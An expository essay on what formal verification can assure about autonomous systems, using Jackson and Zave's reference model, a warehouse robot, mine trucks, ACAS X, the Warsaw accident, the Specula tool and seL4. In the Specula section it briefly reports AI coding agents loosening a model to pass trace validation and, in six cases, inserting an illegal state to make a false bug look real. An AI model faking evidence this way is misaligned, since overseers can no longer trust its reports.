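# What verification can and cannot assure about autonomous systems: models against requirements, implementations against specifications

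## What are the two checks, and how do they fit together?

Verification means determining whether a system meets its requirements. Engineers have long applied it to hardware and software, and they now apply it to autonomous systems, meaning vehicles, aircraft and robots that work out for themselves how to reach a goal people give them. Much of verification is testing, but some is mathematical proof, which can cover every case that meets its premises rather than only the cases tested.

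The word "verified" can refer to either of two checks. The requirements check shows that a model of the system, which is a simplified mathematical description of the machine and its surroundings, meets the system's requirements. The implementation check shows that the implementation, which is the program together with the hardware that runs it, never does anything its specification rules out. A robot can pass either check and fail the other, and the two checks reveal largely different kinds of faults.

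### The reference model

*A Reference Model for Requirements and Specifications* (Gunter, Gunter and colleagues, 2000) puts both checks into one small scheme. Pamela Zave, one of the paper's four authors, recounts in *Foundations of Requirements Engineering* that it condensed several years of work. She says she and Michael Jackson began that work because basic matters puzzled them, such as what it means to refine a requirement.

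The scheme rests on the distinction Jackson (1997) draws in *The meaning of requirements* between the machine and the environment. The machine is what the developers build, a general-purpose computer running their software. The environment is the part of the world where they will install it and where people will judge its effects. A requirement is a condition on the environment that the customer wants to make true, such as that a warehouse delivery robot never drives into a person or an object standing in its path. A domain assumption (Jackson's own term is "environment assertion") is also a condition on the environment, but one that people take to hold whatever the machine does, such as how well the brakes grip on that floor or what a laser scanner can see. Jackson describes requirements as being in the optative mood, because they express a wish, and domain assumptions as being in the indicative,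 because they state what somebody claims to know.

The robot's computer receives numbers from a scanner and sends a signal to the brakes. It has no direct access to people or pallets. A specification is a precise statement of what the machine must do, in terms of these inputs and outputs. *Deriving Specifications from Requirements* (Jackson and Zave, 1995) gives three rules for specifications. Everything a specification mentions must be shared by the machine and the environment. Everything it constrains must be under the machine's control. Whether the machine must act at a given moment may depend only on what has happened up to then. Many statements that sound like specifications break one of these rules. "Stop when a person is near" fails because a person is not an input. "Keep the scanner's readings above 1.5 m" fails because the environment controls the readings. "Brake 1.5 m before any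 collision" fails because it depends on a future event. "Send the stop command whenever a reading is at or below the threshold" satisfies all three rules.

Gunter and her co-authors gave each ingredient a letter. (Other writers use E or D where they have W, which makes no difference to the logic.)

| Letter | Meaning | In the warehouse robot |
|---|---|---|
| W | domain assumptions | the top speed, the grip of the brakes, what the scanner can see and how often it sends a reading |
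| R | requirement | the robot never drives into a person or an object standing in its path |
| S | specification | send the stop command whenever a reading is at or below the threshold |
| P | program | the code in the robot's controller |
| M | machine, in the narrow sense of the bare computer | the processor on which the code runs |

The two checks are then two statements of the same form:

W, S ⊨ R  (requirements check)

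M, P ⊨ S  (implementation check)

The sign ⊨ means that in every situation in which everything on its left is true, what stands on its right is true as well. Suppose that both statements hold, and take any situation in which the domain assumptions are true, the processor works as its manual describes and the program is the one running on it. By the implementation check, S is true in that situation. So W and S are both true in it, and by the requirements check R is true too. Hence

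W, M, P ⊨ R

and this is the claim that the owner of the warehouse cares about: with this program on this processor, in surroundings of this kind, the robot does not drive into anyone. S has dropped out, much as the middle term drops out of a syllogism. Without the implementation check, nothing connects the program to S. Without the requirements check, nothing connects S to the people in the aisle.

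Although S disappears from the result, Jackson argues that it is useful because it divides the labour. People who know about warehouses can reason from S to R without reading the program, and programmers can reason from the program to S without knowing how warehouses work.

For the requirements check, Jackson also insists that R follow from the stated assumptions and S "with no further knowledge of the environment". If the argument depends on forklift drivers slowing down at corners, that assumption has to go into W, where somebody can dispute it. Sometimes the check shows that no specification can meet the requirement. Jackson imagines a customer who wants a lift to cancel a passenger's request if the passenger gets out early. With ordinary lift equipment, the machine cannot tell one passenger from another, so no program can do this until somebody changes the equipment.

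Contradictory premises entail everything, so R follows from any W that contradicts itself. Suppose W contains both the assumption that the brakes always achieve a certain deceleration and the assumption that the cold-store floor is too slippery for it. No situation satisfies W, so R follows only because there is no case to examine. *Verification and Validation (V&V)*, a book chapter on safety-related software, repeats Jackson's warning that different specialists help to write different parts of the requirements for embedded systems, and that these parts easily contradict one another, often without anyone noticing.

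### A warehouse robot with three faults

Suppose the robot drives at 2 m/s, and its brakes take effect 0.25 s after a scanner reading arrives, then slow it at 2 m/s². During the delay the robot covers 2 × 0.25 = 0.5 m. The braking distance from speed v at deceleration a is v²/(2a), which here is 4/4 = 1.0 m. The robot therefore needs 1.5 m to stop, and the designer sets the threshold in S at 1.5 m. S must also limit how long the program takes to send the brake command, because that time is part of the 0.25 s delay. The rest of the delay is a property of the brakes and belongs in W.

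But the scanner sends a reading only every 0.1 s, and the robot moves 0.2 m in that time. As the robot approaches a stationary object, the last reading above the threshold D may be only just above it, so the object may be barely more than D − 0.2 m away at the next reading. The robot needs 1.5 m to stop, so D must be at least 1.7 m to ensure that it stops in time. With a threshold of 1.5 m, an object 1.51 m away at one reading is 1.31 m away at the next. The robot then runs 0.5 m at full speed, brakes over the remaining 0.81 m and hits the object at roughly 0.9 m/s.

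This is a design fault, so even a program that implements the design correctly will have it. An engineer can find it through the requirements check, because the deduction from W and S to R fails at the step just described. This works only if W includes the interval between readings. If W instead models a scanner that measures continuously, 1.5 m is enough and the proof succeeds.

Suppose the designer corrects the threshold to 1.7 m. (A real design would add a margin.) The scanner reports distances in whole millimetres, but the programmer assumes they are in centimetres. An object 1.7 m away produces the number 1,700, which the program treats as 17 m. The program sends the stop command only when the number has fallen to 170, with the object 17 cm away. At 2 m/s the robot covers 17 cm in 0.085 s, long before the brakes take effect, so it hits the object at full speed. The requirements check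 cannot expose this error because it does not involve P, and R still follows from W and S. The implementation check exposes it as soon as somebody considers an input of 1,000, for which S requires a stop command but the program sends none.

Whether the programmer is at fault depends on how the designer wrote S. If S contains the phrase "1.7 m" but doesn't specify the units of the incoming number, it is hard to blame the programmer. Jackson and Zave's rules suggest a better version, in which the program must send the stop command whenever the number is 1,700 or less. The fact that the number counts millimetres then belongs in W, because it is about the scanner. If the designer, rather than the programmer, had assumed centimetres and put 170 in S, the program could have passed the implementation check despite the error. The requirements check would have caught it, because a threshold of 170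 does not ensure R when the scanner counts millimetres.

Suppose the threshold and the units are both right. The scanner's beam sweeps a flat plane a little above the floor, and W includes the assumption that anything the robot could run into crosses that plane. A driver leaves a forklift beside the aisle with its raised tines sticking out across the aisle, above the beam. The scanner detects nothing, and the robot drives into the tines at 2 m/s. Both checks had succeeded without error, since the program does what S requires and R follows from W and S. But W is false in this warehouse, so the deduction, though valid, doesn't guarantee R. Repeating the checks would not help, because the requirements check assumes W and the implementation check doesn't use it, so someone has to inspect the aisle to find out whether W is true.

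An aircraft accident shows how ordinary such an assumption can appear. *What are requirements?* (Easterbrook, 2004), a draft textbook chapter, uses Jackson's example of reverse thrust, which slows an aircraft after landing but is especially dangerous in flight. The requirement is that reverse thrust be available only when the aircraft is moving on the runway. Software cannot sense that directly, so the specification ties reverse thrust to pulses from sensors on the wheels. This relies on two domain assumptions: that the pulses come if and only if the wheels are turning, and that the wheels turn if and only if the aircraft is moving on the runway. On 14 September 1993, a Lufthansa flight from Frankfurt touched down very lightly on a wet runway in Warsaw. The flight computer failed to detect the landing, and the pilot could not engage reverse thrust. The aircraft overran the runway, crashed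 and caught fire, and two people died. Easterbrook notes several factors, but counts the failure of reverse thrust and spoilers to deploy at first touchdown as a major one. Jackson's example of a program that fails to meet its specification is the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine, whose failures he attributes to relatively straightforward programming errors.

Aviation engineers sort causes in much the same way. DeSalvo and Fogarty (2016), in *Safety Issues and Shortcomings With Requirements Definition, Validation, and Verification Processes*, a Boeing study for the US Federal Aviation Administration, examined eight scenarios, questioned experts and arrived at four major root causes. One was incomplete, incorrect or missing requirements. Another was the incorrect implementation of requirements that were otherwise correct. (The remaining two concerned planning and the analysis of changes.)

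### Validation, and the trouble with the words

Both checks start from a written R, but R may not describe what people need. A robot that never leaves its charging station satisfies the requirement never to drive into anything. The people in the warehouse also need deliveries, and presumably don't want a robot to stop permanently in front of the fire exit. Validation means finding out whether the requirements are the ones people need, which no deduction from W and S can establish.

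Easterbrook draws the boundary a little differently. He counts both checks as verification, and reserves validation for whether the developers have found and understood all the relevant requirements and all the relevant properties of the domain. The forklift's raised tines belong among the domain properties. In his view, the two checks can in principle be objective, and even automatic, if people write everything down precisely enough. He adds that this is hard and perhaps expensive for requirements and domain properties, so people usually do the requirements check by hand, if at all. Validation stays subjective because two people may honestly disagree about what is true of the world or what anyone needs.

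Barry Boehm defined validation by the question "am I building the right product?" and verification by "am I building the product right?", a well-known distinction that the textbook *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems* repeats. The two checks both fall under the second question. A robot with the 1.5 m threshold and a robot with the wrong units are both built wrongly, but different people would have to correct the errors.

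The standards are even less consistent. In IEC 61508, an international standard for electrical and electronic systems that perform safety functions, verification means showing that the outputs of each development phase meet the requirements for that phase. Software validation means confirming that the software satisfies its safety requirements specification. RTCA/DO-254, a standard for electronic hardware in aircraft, uses the words differently. According to the definitions quoted in a Siemens white paper, validation determines that the requirements are correct and complete, while verification evaluates an implementation to determine that it has met them. So an engineer who compares a finished product with its written requirements is validating under IEC 61508 and verifying under DO-254. US Department of Energy (DOE) directives give "verification and validation" a single definition, which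 covers whether the requirements are complete and correct, whether each phase fulfils the conditions set by the previous one, and whether the final system complies with its specified requirements.

Part of the confusion comes from the word "requirements". In many standards it means a document, and much of what engineers write there is what Jackson would call a specification. *Verification and Validation (V&V)* observes that this usage leaves no word for software that fulfils its requirements specification but acts inappropriately in circumstances the specification does not cover. The meaning of "specification" also varies: *A Design Theory for AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026) uses it for a larger reference document that also holds domain specifications and acceptance scenarios, and distinguishes this from Jackson's narrower sense. A reader therefore learns little from the claim that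 a product is verified or validated without knowing what was compared with what. Comparing the code with a list of required outputs leaves open whether those outputs keep anyone safe, and comparing a simulation with the safety goal leaves the code unchecked.

### Why autonomy makes W hard to write down

ISO (2021) defines autonomy in its robotics vocabulary as the ability to perform intended tasks based on current state and sensing, without human intervention. A welding robot in a car plant might have a fair amount of autonomy under that definition. In *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems*, Leahy, Asgari and colleagues (2024) find no universal agreement on the term but some consensus on three characteristics: the system makes its own decisions in pursuit of a goal, people intervene little, and the surroundings are complex and unpredictable. They call a robot in an assembly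 plant automated rather than autonomous, though it may work alone and even intelligently, because its owners control the conditions so strictly that they can predict everything it does.

The difference matters most for W. A fence surrounds the assembly robot, and the engineers who write W are describing a place that they or their colleagues arranged. The warehouse robot shares its aisles with drivers, visitors, shrink-wrap and newly unloaded goods. Leahy and colleagues point out that "unknown unknowns", features of the surroundings that nobody anticipated at design time, are inherently impossible to model, so designers can only model what they expect. Jackson had earlier argued more generally that unlimited considerations may bear on any statement about the physical world, so any general statement about the environment may have unlimited exceptions. One such statement is "Everything the robot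 could hit crosses the scanner's plane". Engineers can amend it for raised tines, a ladder, a hanging strap or a person leaning out from a shelf, but they have no assurance that the list is complete.

The environment also changes once the system is in use. Jackson therefore asks that W describe the environment as it will be after the machine is installed, but concedes that this can be very hard to predict, especially when it depends on human habits. For example, forklift drivers who learn that the robot always stops for them may start cutting in front of it. *From Failure to Alignment* (2026) applies the same scheme to machine-learning systems and also traces many failures to domain assumptions that are underspecified, are violated, or change over time, even when the specification appears correct.

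Designers can respond by narrowing the claim. Easterbrook describes deliberately using assumptions that people know to be false in some places to restrict where a system should operate, and he regards recording these assumptions as one of the reasons for stating domain properties. Carmakers do something similar with the operational design domain, the set of conditions (such as road, weather and time of day) for which they have designed a driving system. The warehouse could require drivers to lower the tines before leaving a forklift. This would make W easier to believe, although W would then include the assumption that drivers follow the rule even at the end of a long shift.

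## What does checking a model against its requirements establish?

The requirements check, W, S ⊨ R, has to cover every situation that the domain assumptions and the specification allow, which is usually far more than anyone could test. Engineers therefore combine W and S into one model, which consists of the possible states of the machine and its surroundings and the steps between them. They can then have a computer search all the states, which is called model checking, or they can prove that no sequence of steps breaks the requirement.

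### Two methods on one small example

Two driverless trucks in a mine share a tunnel that is wide enough for only one of them. Each truck is either away from the tunnel (A), cleared to enter it (C) or inside it (I). R is that the trucks are never both inside. A designer proposes these rules:

- A truck that is away may become cleared if the other truck is not inside.
- A cleared truck may drive in.
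- A truck that is inside may leave, and is then away.

A pair of letters describes the state of both trucks, so CA means the first truck is cleared and the second is away. There are nine such pairs.

A model checker starts at AA and works outwards. One step leads to CA or AC, and a second leads to IA, CC or AI. From CC it reaches IC and CI. In IC the second truck already has its clearance, so it can drive in, which gives II. The checker then stops and prints the counterexample AA → CA → CC → IC → II, which it can reconstruct because it recorded how it first reached each state. No shorter path to II exists, because the checker explores all the states at one distance from the start before moving to the next. An engineer can see from the path that the fault was clearing both trucks before either had entered.

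Suppose the designer changes the first rule so that a truck may become cleared only if the other truck is away. The checker now finds only five reachable states: AA, CA, AC, IA and AI. None of them is II, so R holds however long the trucks run and in whatever order they move, provided they follow the rules.

The deductive method needs an invariant, a statement that is true at the start, that every step preserves and that implies R. R itself will not do. The state IC satisfies R, but one step from it leads to II. Under the new rules the trucks never reach IC, but R alone does not exclude it. The stronger statement "at least one truck is away" does work:

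1. It is true in AA.
2. A truck can become cleared only while the other is away, and the other stays away during that step.
3. A truck that drives in was cleared beforehand, so the truck that was away must be the other one, and it still is.
4. A truck that leaves the tunnel is itself away afterwards.
5. If at least one truck is away, they are not both inside.

(Many writers call any statement that is true in every reachable state an invariant. R is an invariant in that sense. The kind that a proof needs is often called an inductive invariant.)

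Model checking takes less ingenuity and supplies a counterexample when R fails. The difficulty is that the number of states multiplies with every variable. Ten trucks have 59,049 combinations of positions, although the rules make most of them unreachable. *Specula* (Cheng, Su and colleagues, 2026) reports a run in which the model checker TLC visited 393 million distinct states of a single module. Engineers often stop such a search at a fixed depth, in which case finding no counterexample shows only that R holds for behaviours up to that length.

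The invariant, by contrast, works for any number of trucks. If a truck may become cleared only when all the others are away, "at most one truck is not away" remains true after every step, by the same argument. Deduction can also handle quantities that vary continuously, such as an aircraft's height, where nobody can list the states. But somebody has to think of the invariant, and failing to find one doesn't show that R is false.

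### The proof about ACAS X

ACAS X is a collision-avoidance system that the US Federal Aviation Administration developed to succeed the one now mandatory on large passenger aircraft. It gives the pilot only vertical advice, such as "climb at 1,500 ft/min or more" or "do not climb". The advice comes mainly from a huge table of scores, which the designers computed by optimisation, with a large penalty for a collision and a small one for disturbing the pilot.

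The table is too large to put into a proof. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015), in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, therefore worked out where each piece of advice would be safe, proved their answer correct, and then checked whether the table agreed with it. They required that there be no near mid-air collision, which occurs when two aircraft are within 500 ft of each other horizontally and 100 ft vertically at the same time. The other aircraft, the intruder, must therefore stay outside a flat, puck-shaped region around the pilot's own aircraft.

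Their domain assumptions were strong. The system knows all positions and speeds perfectly. The intruder flies in a straight line at constant speed, and the pilot's aircraft does not turn or change its horizontal speed. The pilot starts following the advice within a set delay (at most 5 seconds for most advice) and then accelerates vertically at no less than a quarter of g.

Take an aircraft with vertical speed v whose pilot gets the advice to climb at a rate of at least u, and suppose for now that the pilot reacts at once. The weakest response that still counts as compliance is to accelerate at exactly a = g/4 until the aircraft reaches u, and then to hold that rate. After t seconds the aircraft's height, relative to where it started, is

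½at² + vt  (until t = (u − v)/a)

ut − (u − v)²/(2a)  (from then on)

Any other compliant response keeps the aircraft on or above this curve. An intruder is therefore safe if it always stays below or to the side of the puck as the puck slides along the curve. No position above the puck's path is safe in this way, because the pilot may climb faster than the advice requires. The positions and speeds that pass this test form the safe region of the advice.

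For example, an aircraft descending at 1,500 ft/min (25 ft/s) that is advised to climb at 1,500 ft/min takes about 3 seconds to stop descending, and loses v²/(2a), or about 39 ft. The puck extends 100 ft further down, so an intruder in level flight that passes underneath at that moment must be more than about 139 ft below the starting height. If the pilot takes 3 seconds to react and the aircraft accelerates the wrong way at g/3 in the meantime, as in Jeannin and her co-authors' worst case, the intruder must be more than about 427 ft below the starting height.

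*Refactoring-as-Propositions*, a later paper that reuses these regions, puts the theorem in a compact form. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) writes it, apart from some notation, as

(init ∧ L) → [((advisory; ?L ∪ skip); acc; motion)*] nocol

L means that the aircraft are in the safe region of the current advice, and "init" covers a few simple conditions, such as constants not being negative. The square brackets mean "after every possible run", and the star allows any number of rounds. In each round the system either gives new advice, which must pass the test L, or leaves the old advice in force. Then the pilot chooses an acceleration and the aircraft move. The conclusion is that no near mid-air collision occurs. Like "at least one truck is away", L holds at the start, stays true after every round and rules out a collision. The researchers checked the proof with KeYmaera, a theorem prover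 for hybrid systems, which combine discrete decisions with continuous motion.

The theorem applies to any advisory system that respects the safe regions, which serve as S in the reference model. Whether ACAS X respects them is a separate question, closer to the implementation check. To answer it, the researchers rewrote the regions as plain inequalities, proved that these were equivalent to the originals, and tested the table's advice at each of its 648,591,384,375 stored points. They counted a point as a counterexample if the table's advice failed the safety condition but some other advice would have passed. They found 15.16 billion counterexamples (2.3% of the points) with a 3-second delay and 15.64 billion (2.4%) with an immediate reaction. The remaining 97.7% in the delayed case includes points at which no advice would have passed, so it is not a safety score.

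In one counterexample, the pilot's aircraft is climbing at 3,000 ft/min and the intruder, 1,200 ft higher, is descending at the same rate. If neither changes course, they pass each other's altitude well before they meet horizontally. But the table's advice is "do not climb". The pilot levels off, and about 20 seconds later the intruder passes within 67 ft vertically. The researchers traced this to poor estimates of horizontal timing in the table, and the developers began improving them.

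The developers also objected to many of the counterexamples. ACAS X deliberately starts with mild advice, or none, and strengthens it later if necessary, whereas the safe regions require each piece of advice to be safe even if the pilot follows it forever. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, responded with a weaker condition, under which advice is "safeable" if it is safe or if later advice can still make it safe. They tested both conditions on the same table, using sixteen combinations of delays and accelerations. The original condition gave about 15 billion counterexamples for each combination, even though they applied it only to the roughly 196 billion points at which the previous advice was "clear of conflict". The safeable condition gave between 32 million and 899 million over the whole table.

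These counts do not measure how often ACAS X would cause a collision, because the conditions are sufficient for safety but not necessary, and advice that fails them may still be harmless. Passing at one point also does not show that the advice nearby is safe. In flight, ACAS X blends the scores of neighbouring points, so in the middle of a cell it can select advice that is not the best choice at any of the corners. Jeannin and colleagues therefore call the comparison a thorough test "but not a verification". The comparison also leaves out the scores that ACAS X adds in flight, for example to allow for nearby ground. Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2022) later loosened the assumptions about motion by letting both aircraft make independent decisions and change velocity. They prove conditions under which the pilot's own aircraft always has some manoeuvre that prevents a collision.

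### The requirement may be wrong or incomplete

The dispute over safe and safeable advice was about what the developers wanted, so no theorem prover could have resolved it. Rozier, in *Specification*, a paper from a 2016 invited talk, argues that writing down what a system should do is arguably the biggest bottleneck in verifying autonomous systems. She uses "specification" to mean a formula for required behaviour, which is mostly what Jackson would call a requirement. She cites a study of a protocol for automated air traffic control, in which she and her colleagues spent over 100 hours writing the model and formulas, and the model checker then ran for less than 10 hours. A follow-up study of a more complex version took over 1,000 person-hours to prepare 1,620 checks, which ran for about 5 minutes each, or some 135 hours of computing.

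These figures come from one line of work at NASA and predate language models that can draft formulas. But Rozier's description of the source material suggests why the work is slow. Some critical systems never get what she would regard as formal requirements, or get them only when testing starts. Where documents exist, they may mix the definition of the system, its intended behaviour and legal wording, sometimes in a single sentence. Somebody has to decide which parts are requirements, and model checking does not test whether that decision was right.

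Automated coverage checks look for parts of the system's behaviour that no requirement touches. In the tunnel example, a truck could wait at the entrance all day without violating R, because R doesn't depend on waiting time. A coverage check could reveal the gap, but only the people who run the mine can decide the longest acceptable wait.

Realizability checks are harder because they test whether any controller could meet the requirements whatever its surroundings do. The requirement "Each morning, clear exactly those trucks that will not break down that day" is not contradictory, since a controller might guess right. But no controller can guarantee meeting it, because it has to decide before any breakdown happens. Even a controller that clears no trucks violates the requirement if any truck gets through the day without breaking down. Rozier notes that such checks take a lot of computation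 in general, though tools exist for useful special cases.

### Proofs about nothing

Engineers call a proof vacuous if it succeeds only because its assumptions contradict each other, as the assumptions about the brakes and the slippery cold-store floor do. The tool reports success just as it would for a real proof, so someone has to check separately that the assumptions are consistent.

The basic sanity check is to ask for one situation in which all the assumptions are true. A model checker can find it if the engineer reverses the question. Rozier describes how to do this with a "universal" model, one that permits every conceivable behaviour. The engineer asks the checker to verify that the assumptions are never all true together. Here a counterexample is good news, since it is a behaviour that satisfies all of them. If the checker instead reports success, the assumptions are contradictory.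 With a theorem prover, an engineer can try to derive an obvious falsehood, such as 0 = 1, from the assumptions alone. If that works, the earlier proof is worthless. (A failed attempt is weaker evidence, because the prover may simply not have found the contradiction.)

Passing this check is not always enough. Suppose the tunnel is 300 m long and trucks must drive its whole length to leave. One engineer writes that no truck exceeds 2 m/s, and another writes that every truck leaves within 60 seconds of entering. Even at 2 m/s, a truck needs 150 seconds, so both assumptions can be true only if no truck ever enters. The check still passes, because both trucks could stay away forever. R also holds, but only because the tunnel is always empty. Engineers should therefore ask for a behaviour in which something useful happens, such as a truck driving through the tunnel and out the other end.

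Single requirements can be vacuous too. "Whenever a truck breaks down in the tunnel, the other truck stays out until someone has towed the broken one away" is true in the tunnel model because trucks never break down in it. Vacuity checkers detect this by testing whether some part of a formula makes no difference to the result. Rozier also recommends checking whether each formula's negation can be true. If it can't, the formula holds in every model, so the engineer learns nothing about this particular model by verifying it.

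Jeannin and colleagues guarded against a similar problem in the ACAS X proof. A statement about every possible run is trivially true of a model that has no permitted moves left. Their model always allows the system to leave its current advice in force, so it can't get stuck when no new advice is safe.

### Warsaw and the false assumption

A proof can have consistent assumptions and not be vacuous, yet still rely on an assumption that is false. In Jackson's reading of the 1993 Warsaw accident, the control of reverse thrust relied on the false assumption that the wheels turn whenever the aircraft is moving on the runway.

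*Extracts from the Warsaw Accident Report*, the investigators' account, gives more weight to a different sensor, the one that detects compression of the landing gear. The report says the crew had been warned of wind shear and came in faster than usual, as their flight manual instructed. The aircraft touched down so lightly that its left landing gear leg did not compress far enough for the computer to register a landing. The spoilers (panels on the wings that help an aircraft to brake) and the thrust reversers deployed about 9 seconds late. An aircraft moving at 250 km/h covers about 625 m in that time.

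Either way, a signal stood for the fact that the aircraft was on the runway, and the equivalence between the two contains two separate claims:

- If the signal is present, the aircraft is on the runway.
- If the aircraft is on the runway, the signal is present.

To prevent reverse thrust in flight, the designers needed it to be true that whenever the signal was on, the aircraft was on the runway. Nothing in the accident contradicts that claim. To ensure that pilots could brake, they also needed the signal to be on whenever the aircraft was on the runway, and at Warsaw this was false for about 9 seconds. A requirements check that assumed both claims would have succeeded. The sanity checks for contradiction and vacuity would also have passed, because the two claims are consistent and ordinary landings satisfy them.

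An engineer can still find out how much depends on a doubtful assumption by deleting it and running the check again. Without the converse, the proof that reverse thrust stays off in flight still succeeds, but the proof that it is available after touchdown fails. The engineer can then ask landing gear experts whether an aircraft can be on the runway without compressing both legs.

Trials on real equipment can expose such errors before they cause an accident. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026), a workshop report, describes a project on a robotic arm that grasps space debris. The team wrote 20 requirements, verified software against them and ran monitors that checked for violations while the system operated. Some requirements that had appeared satisfactory in simulation exceeded what the physical hardware could do.

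### Does the model match the system?

In the tunnel example the model came first, and programmers could write the trucks' software to follow it. Often, though, the software already exists and someone has to build a model of it. If the model leaves out a step that the program can take, the checker will never examine that step.

In their earlier work, Cheng and colleagues spent months building such models by hand for each system. Specula, which they released in 2026, uses AI coding agents to build them. It is meant for programs where many computers or threads act at once, and where a fault may appear only if events happen in one unusual order. The agents read the code, its documentation, its tests and past bug reports, then write invariants, which state what should always be true, and a model in TLA+, a language for describing systems as states and steps.

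Specula then compares the model with the program by trace validation. The agents add logging to the program, run it and replay the recorded events in the model. If the model does not permit a recorded run, the agents must repair the model. They could cheat by making it too permissive. For example, a model in which computers may vote for any candidate can replay every recorded election, including those that followed strict voting rules. Specula therefore runs the model checker on the repaired model as well. In a model of a program called Kudu, an agent had got a trace to replay by allowing log entries to be overwritten unconditionally. The model checker exposed this bad repair by showing that a delayed message could then erase a committed entry, which the real program does not allow.

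When the checker finds a violation in a model that has passed these tests, the agents try to make the real program go through the same sequence of events. They may delay events but may not put the program directly into a faulty state. Of the violations that reached this stage, 47.5% were real bugs, and 48.8% led the agents to correct the model or its invariants. So even after trace validation, about half of the violations came from errors in the description of the program.

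Across 48 open-source systems, Specula found 249 bugs, of which 207 were new. The model checker found 200 of them, and half of its counterexamples had at most 9 steps. One bug was a deadlock that had been in libgomp, a library that comes with the GCC compiler, for about five years. A full check took a median of 3.7 hours and cost a median of $57. On five of the systems, Specula found 62 bugs, while the same language model (Claude Opus 4.8) found 3 with only standard TLA+ tools and 2 without them. The result depends heavily on the language model, though. Specula found 10 of the 62 bugs with the weaker Sonnet 4.6 and none with Haiku 4.5. In six cases with Sonnet 4.6, the agent broke the rules by inserting an illegal state to make a false bug look real.

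Cheng and colleagues report no false positives, but that is largely their own assessment. They had reported 89 of the bugs to developers, who had confirmed 68. Still, once an agent has reproduced a bug in the running program, nobody needs to trust the model to believe the bug is real. But the value of a search that finds nothing depends entirely on the model. Trace validation covers only recorded runs, and Cheng and colleagues offer no formal guarantee. They concede that undetected differences between a model and the code may cause the search to miss a bug.

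The invariants have a related weakness. The agents cited code and comments as evidence for 87% of them, and documentation or reference literature for only 20%. If the programmers misunderstood what their users needed, the code and its comments may share the mistake, and an invariant inferred from them can repeat it. Reading the code does help agents recognize deliberate design choices. For example, the database MongoDB can be configured to treat an entry as committed before it is safely on disk, and an agent that had relied on the textbook rule would have reported this as a bug.

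## What does checking an implementation against its specification establish?

Trace validation, which Cheng and colleagues used in Specula, compares a model with a program only on recorded runs. The implementation check, M, P ⊨ S, has to cover every run. To prove that it holds, engineers first need a mathematical description of what each kind of instruction in the programming language does to the computer's memory. They can then try to show that the program refines its specification, meaning that the specification allows every behaviour of the program.

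A program can refine its specification S without showing every behaviour S permits. Suppose S requires the warehouse robot to send the stop command for readings of 1,700 mm or less, forbids it above 2,000 mm and permits either choice in between. A program that sends the command whenever the reading is 1,800 mm or less, and not otherwise, refines S, although S also permits other thresholds. This lets a designer leave decisions to the programmer, but it also means that a refinement proof guarantees nothing better than the worst behaviour S permits.

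### Sorting a list

For a single routine, engineers usually write the specification as a precondition, which must be true when the routine starts, and a postcondition, which must be true when it finishes. The notation {A} C {B} means that if A is true when C starts, and C finishes, then B is true afterwards. The caller is responsible for making sure A is true, and if it isn't, C can do anything without violating the specification.

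Suppose someone wants a routine that sorts a list of numbers, and writes the postcondition "the output is in ascending order". A program that ignores its input and returns an empty list satisfies this, because an empty list has no two numbers in the wrong order. A proof tool would correctly accept the program.

The repair is to also require that each number occur as often in the output as in the input. Requiring only that the same numbers appear would let a program turn 3, 1, 3 into 1, 3. With both conditions, each list of numbers has exactly one correct output.

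A careless precondition can also let a useless program count as correct. If the precondition is "the input is already in ascending order", a sorting program that returns its input unchanged meets the specification. The notation covers only runs that finish, so a program that loops forever satisfies any postcondition, and termination needs a separate proof. The specification also doesn't cover running time or memory use.

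Insertion sort shows what a proof looks like. It sorts everything after the first number, then calls a second routine, "insert", to put the first number in its place. The precondition of "insert" is that the list it receives is ascending. Its postcondition is that the result is ascending and contains the elements of that list plus the new number. "Insert" walks past every number smaller than the new one and puts the new one there, so everything before it is smaller and everything after it is at least as large. The proof for the whole sort then goes by induction on the length of the list:

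1. For an empty input the routine returns an empty list, which is ascending and has the same elements.
2. Suppose the routine works for lists of n numbers, and give it n + 1. By supposition it sorts the last n correctly, so "insert" receives an ascending list. The postcondition of "insert" then says that the result is ascending and contains those n numbers and the first one, which are the elements of the input.

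Step 2 uses the precondition and postcondition of "insert" but not its code. A programmer can therefore replace "insert" with a faster version and redo only the proof about "insert". Proofs about large programs are feasible largely because they can be split up this way.

### The seL4 kernel

The kernel is the part of an operating system that has unlimited access to the hardware, so a fault in it can undermine every other program on the machine. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) describe in *seL4* what was, to their knowledge, the first proof that a complete general-purpose kernel meets its specification. seL4 is small for a kernel, with 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code, because it leaves jobs such as controlling devices to ordinary programs. The team wrote the proof in Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant that checked every step.

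The proof connects three descriptions of the kernel:

- The abstract specification gives the effect of every kernel operation, in terms of sets, lists and trees, but not how the kernel achieves it.
- The executable specification adds the algorithms and data structures. The team wrote it as a prototype in the language Haskell and translated it automatically into Isabelle.
- The C code is the kernel that people run. The team brought it into Isabelle with a precise mathematical account of the part of C that they used.

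The scheduler decides which thread of a program runs next. The abstract specification lets it pick any thread that is ready to run, or the idle thread, which does nothing. The executable specification requires it to search a set of queues in order of priority, and the C code implements that search with pointers and arrays. A scheduler that always picked the idle thread would satisfy the abstract specification but not the executable one, so anyone who cares which thread runs has to read both.

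Klein and his co-authors prove refinement between two layers by forward simulation. They define a relation between detailed states and the abstract states they represent, for instance between the queues and the set of ready threads. They then prove that for any pair of related states and any step the detailed machine can take, the abstract machine can take a corresponding step, and the resulting states are also related. So if the machines start in related states, the abstract one can match every step of the detailed one. Since the C code refines the executable specification, which refines the abstract specification, the C code also refines the abstract specification.

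The proof, including its libraries, was 200,000 lines long. It took about 20 person-years, with 11 spent on work specific to seL4 and 9 on general tools. Designing and programming the kernel took 2.2 person-years. In the step from the abstract to the executable specification, about 80% of the effort went into invariants. The team proved more than 150 in all, and every kernel operation has to preserve them. Changing the kernel can therefore require a lot of new proof work. One new feature changed less than 5% of the code but broke several invariants, and the team needed about a person-year to repair the proof. A simpler addition, which combined existing operations, took less than a person-week to re-verify.

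Verifying the C code uncovered 144 defects, after student projects and an adaptation to another processor had exposed 16. Most came from typing errors, misreadings of the specification or places the programmers had forgotten to update, but many could have crashed the kernel or created a security hole. In one, the interrupt controller returned 0xFF to signal that no interrupt was waiting, but one part of the code checked for NULL instead. Like the warehouse programmer's mistake with centimetres, this one concerned the meaning of a number from a device.

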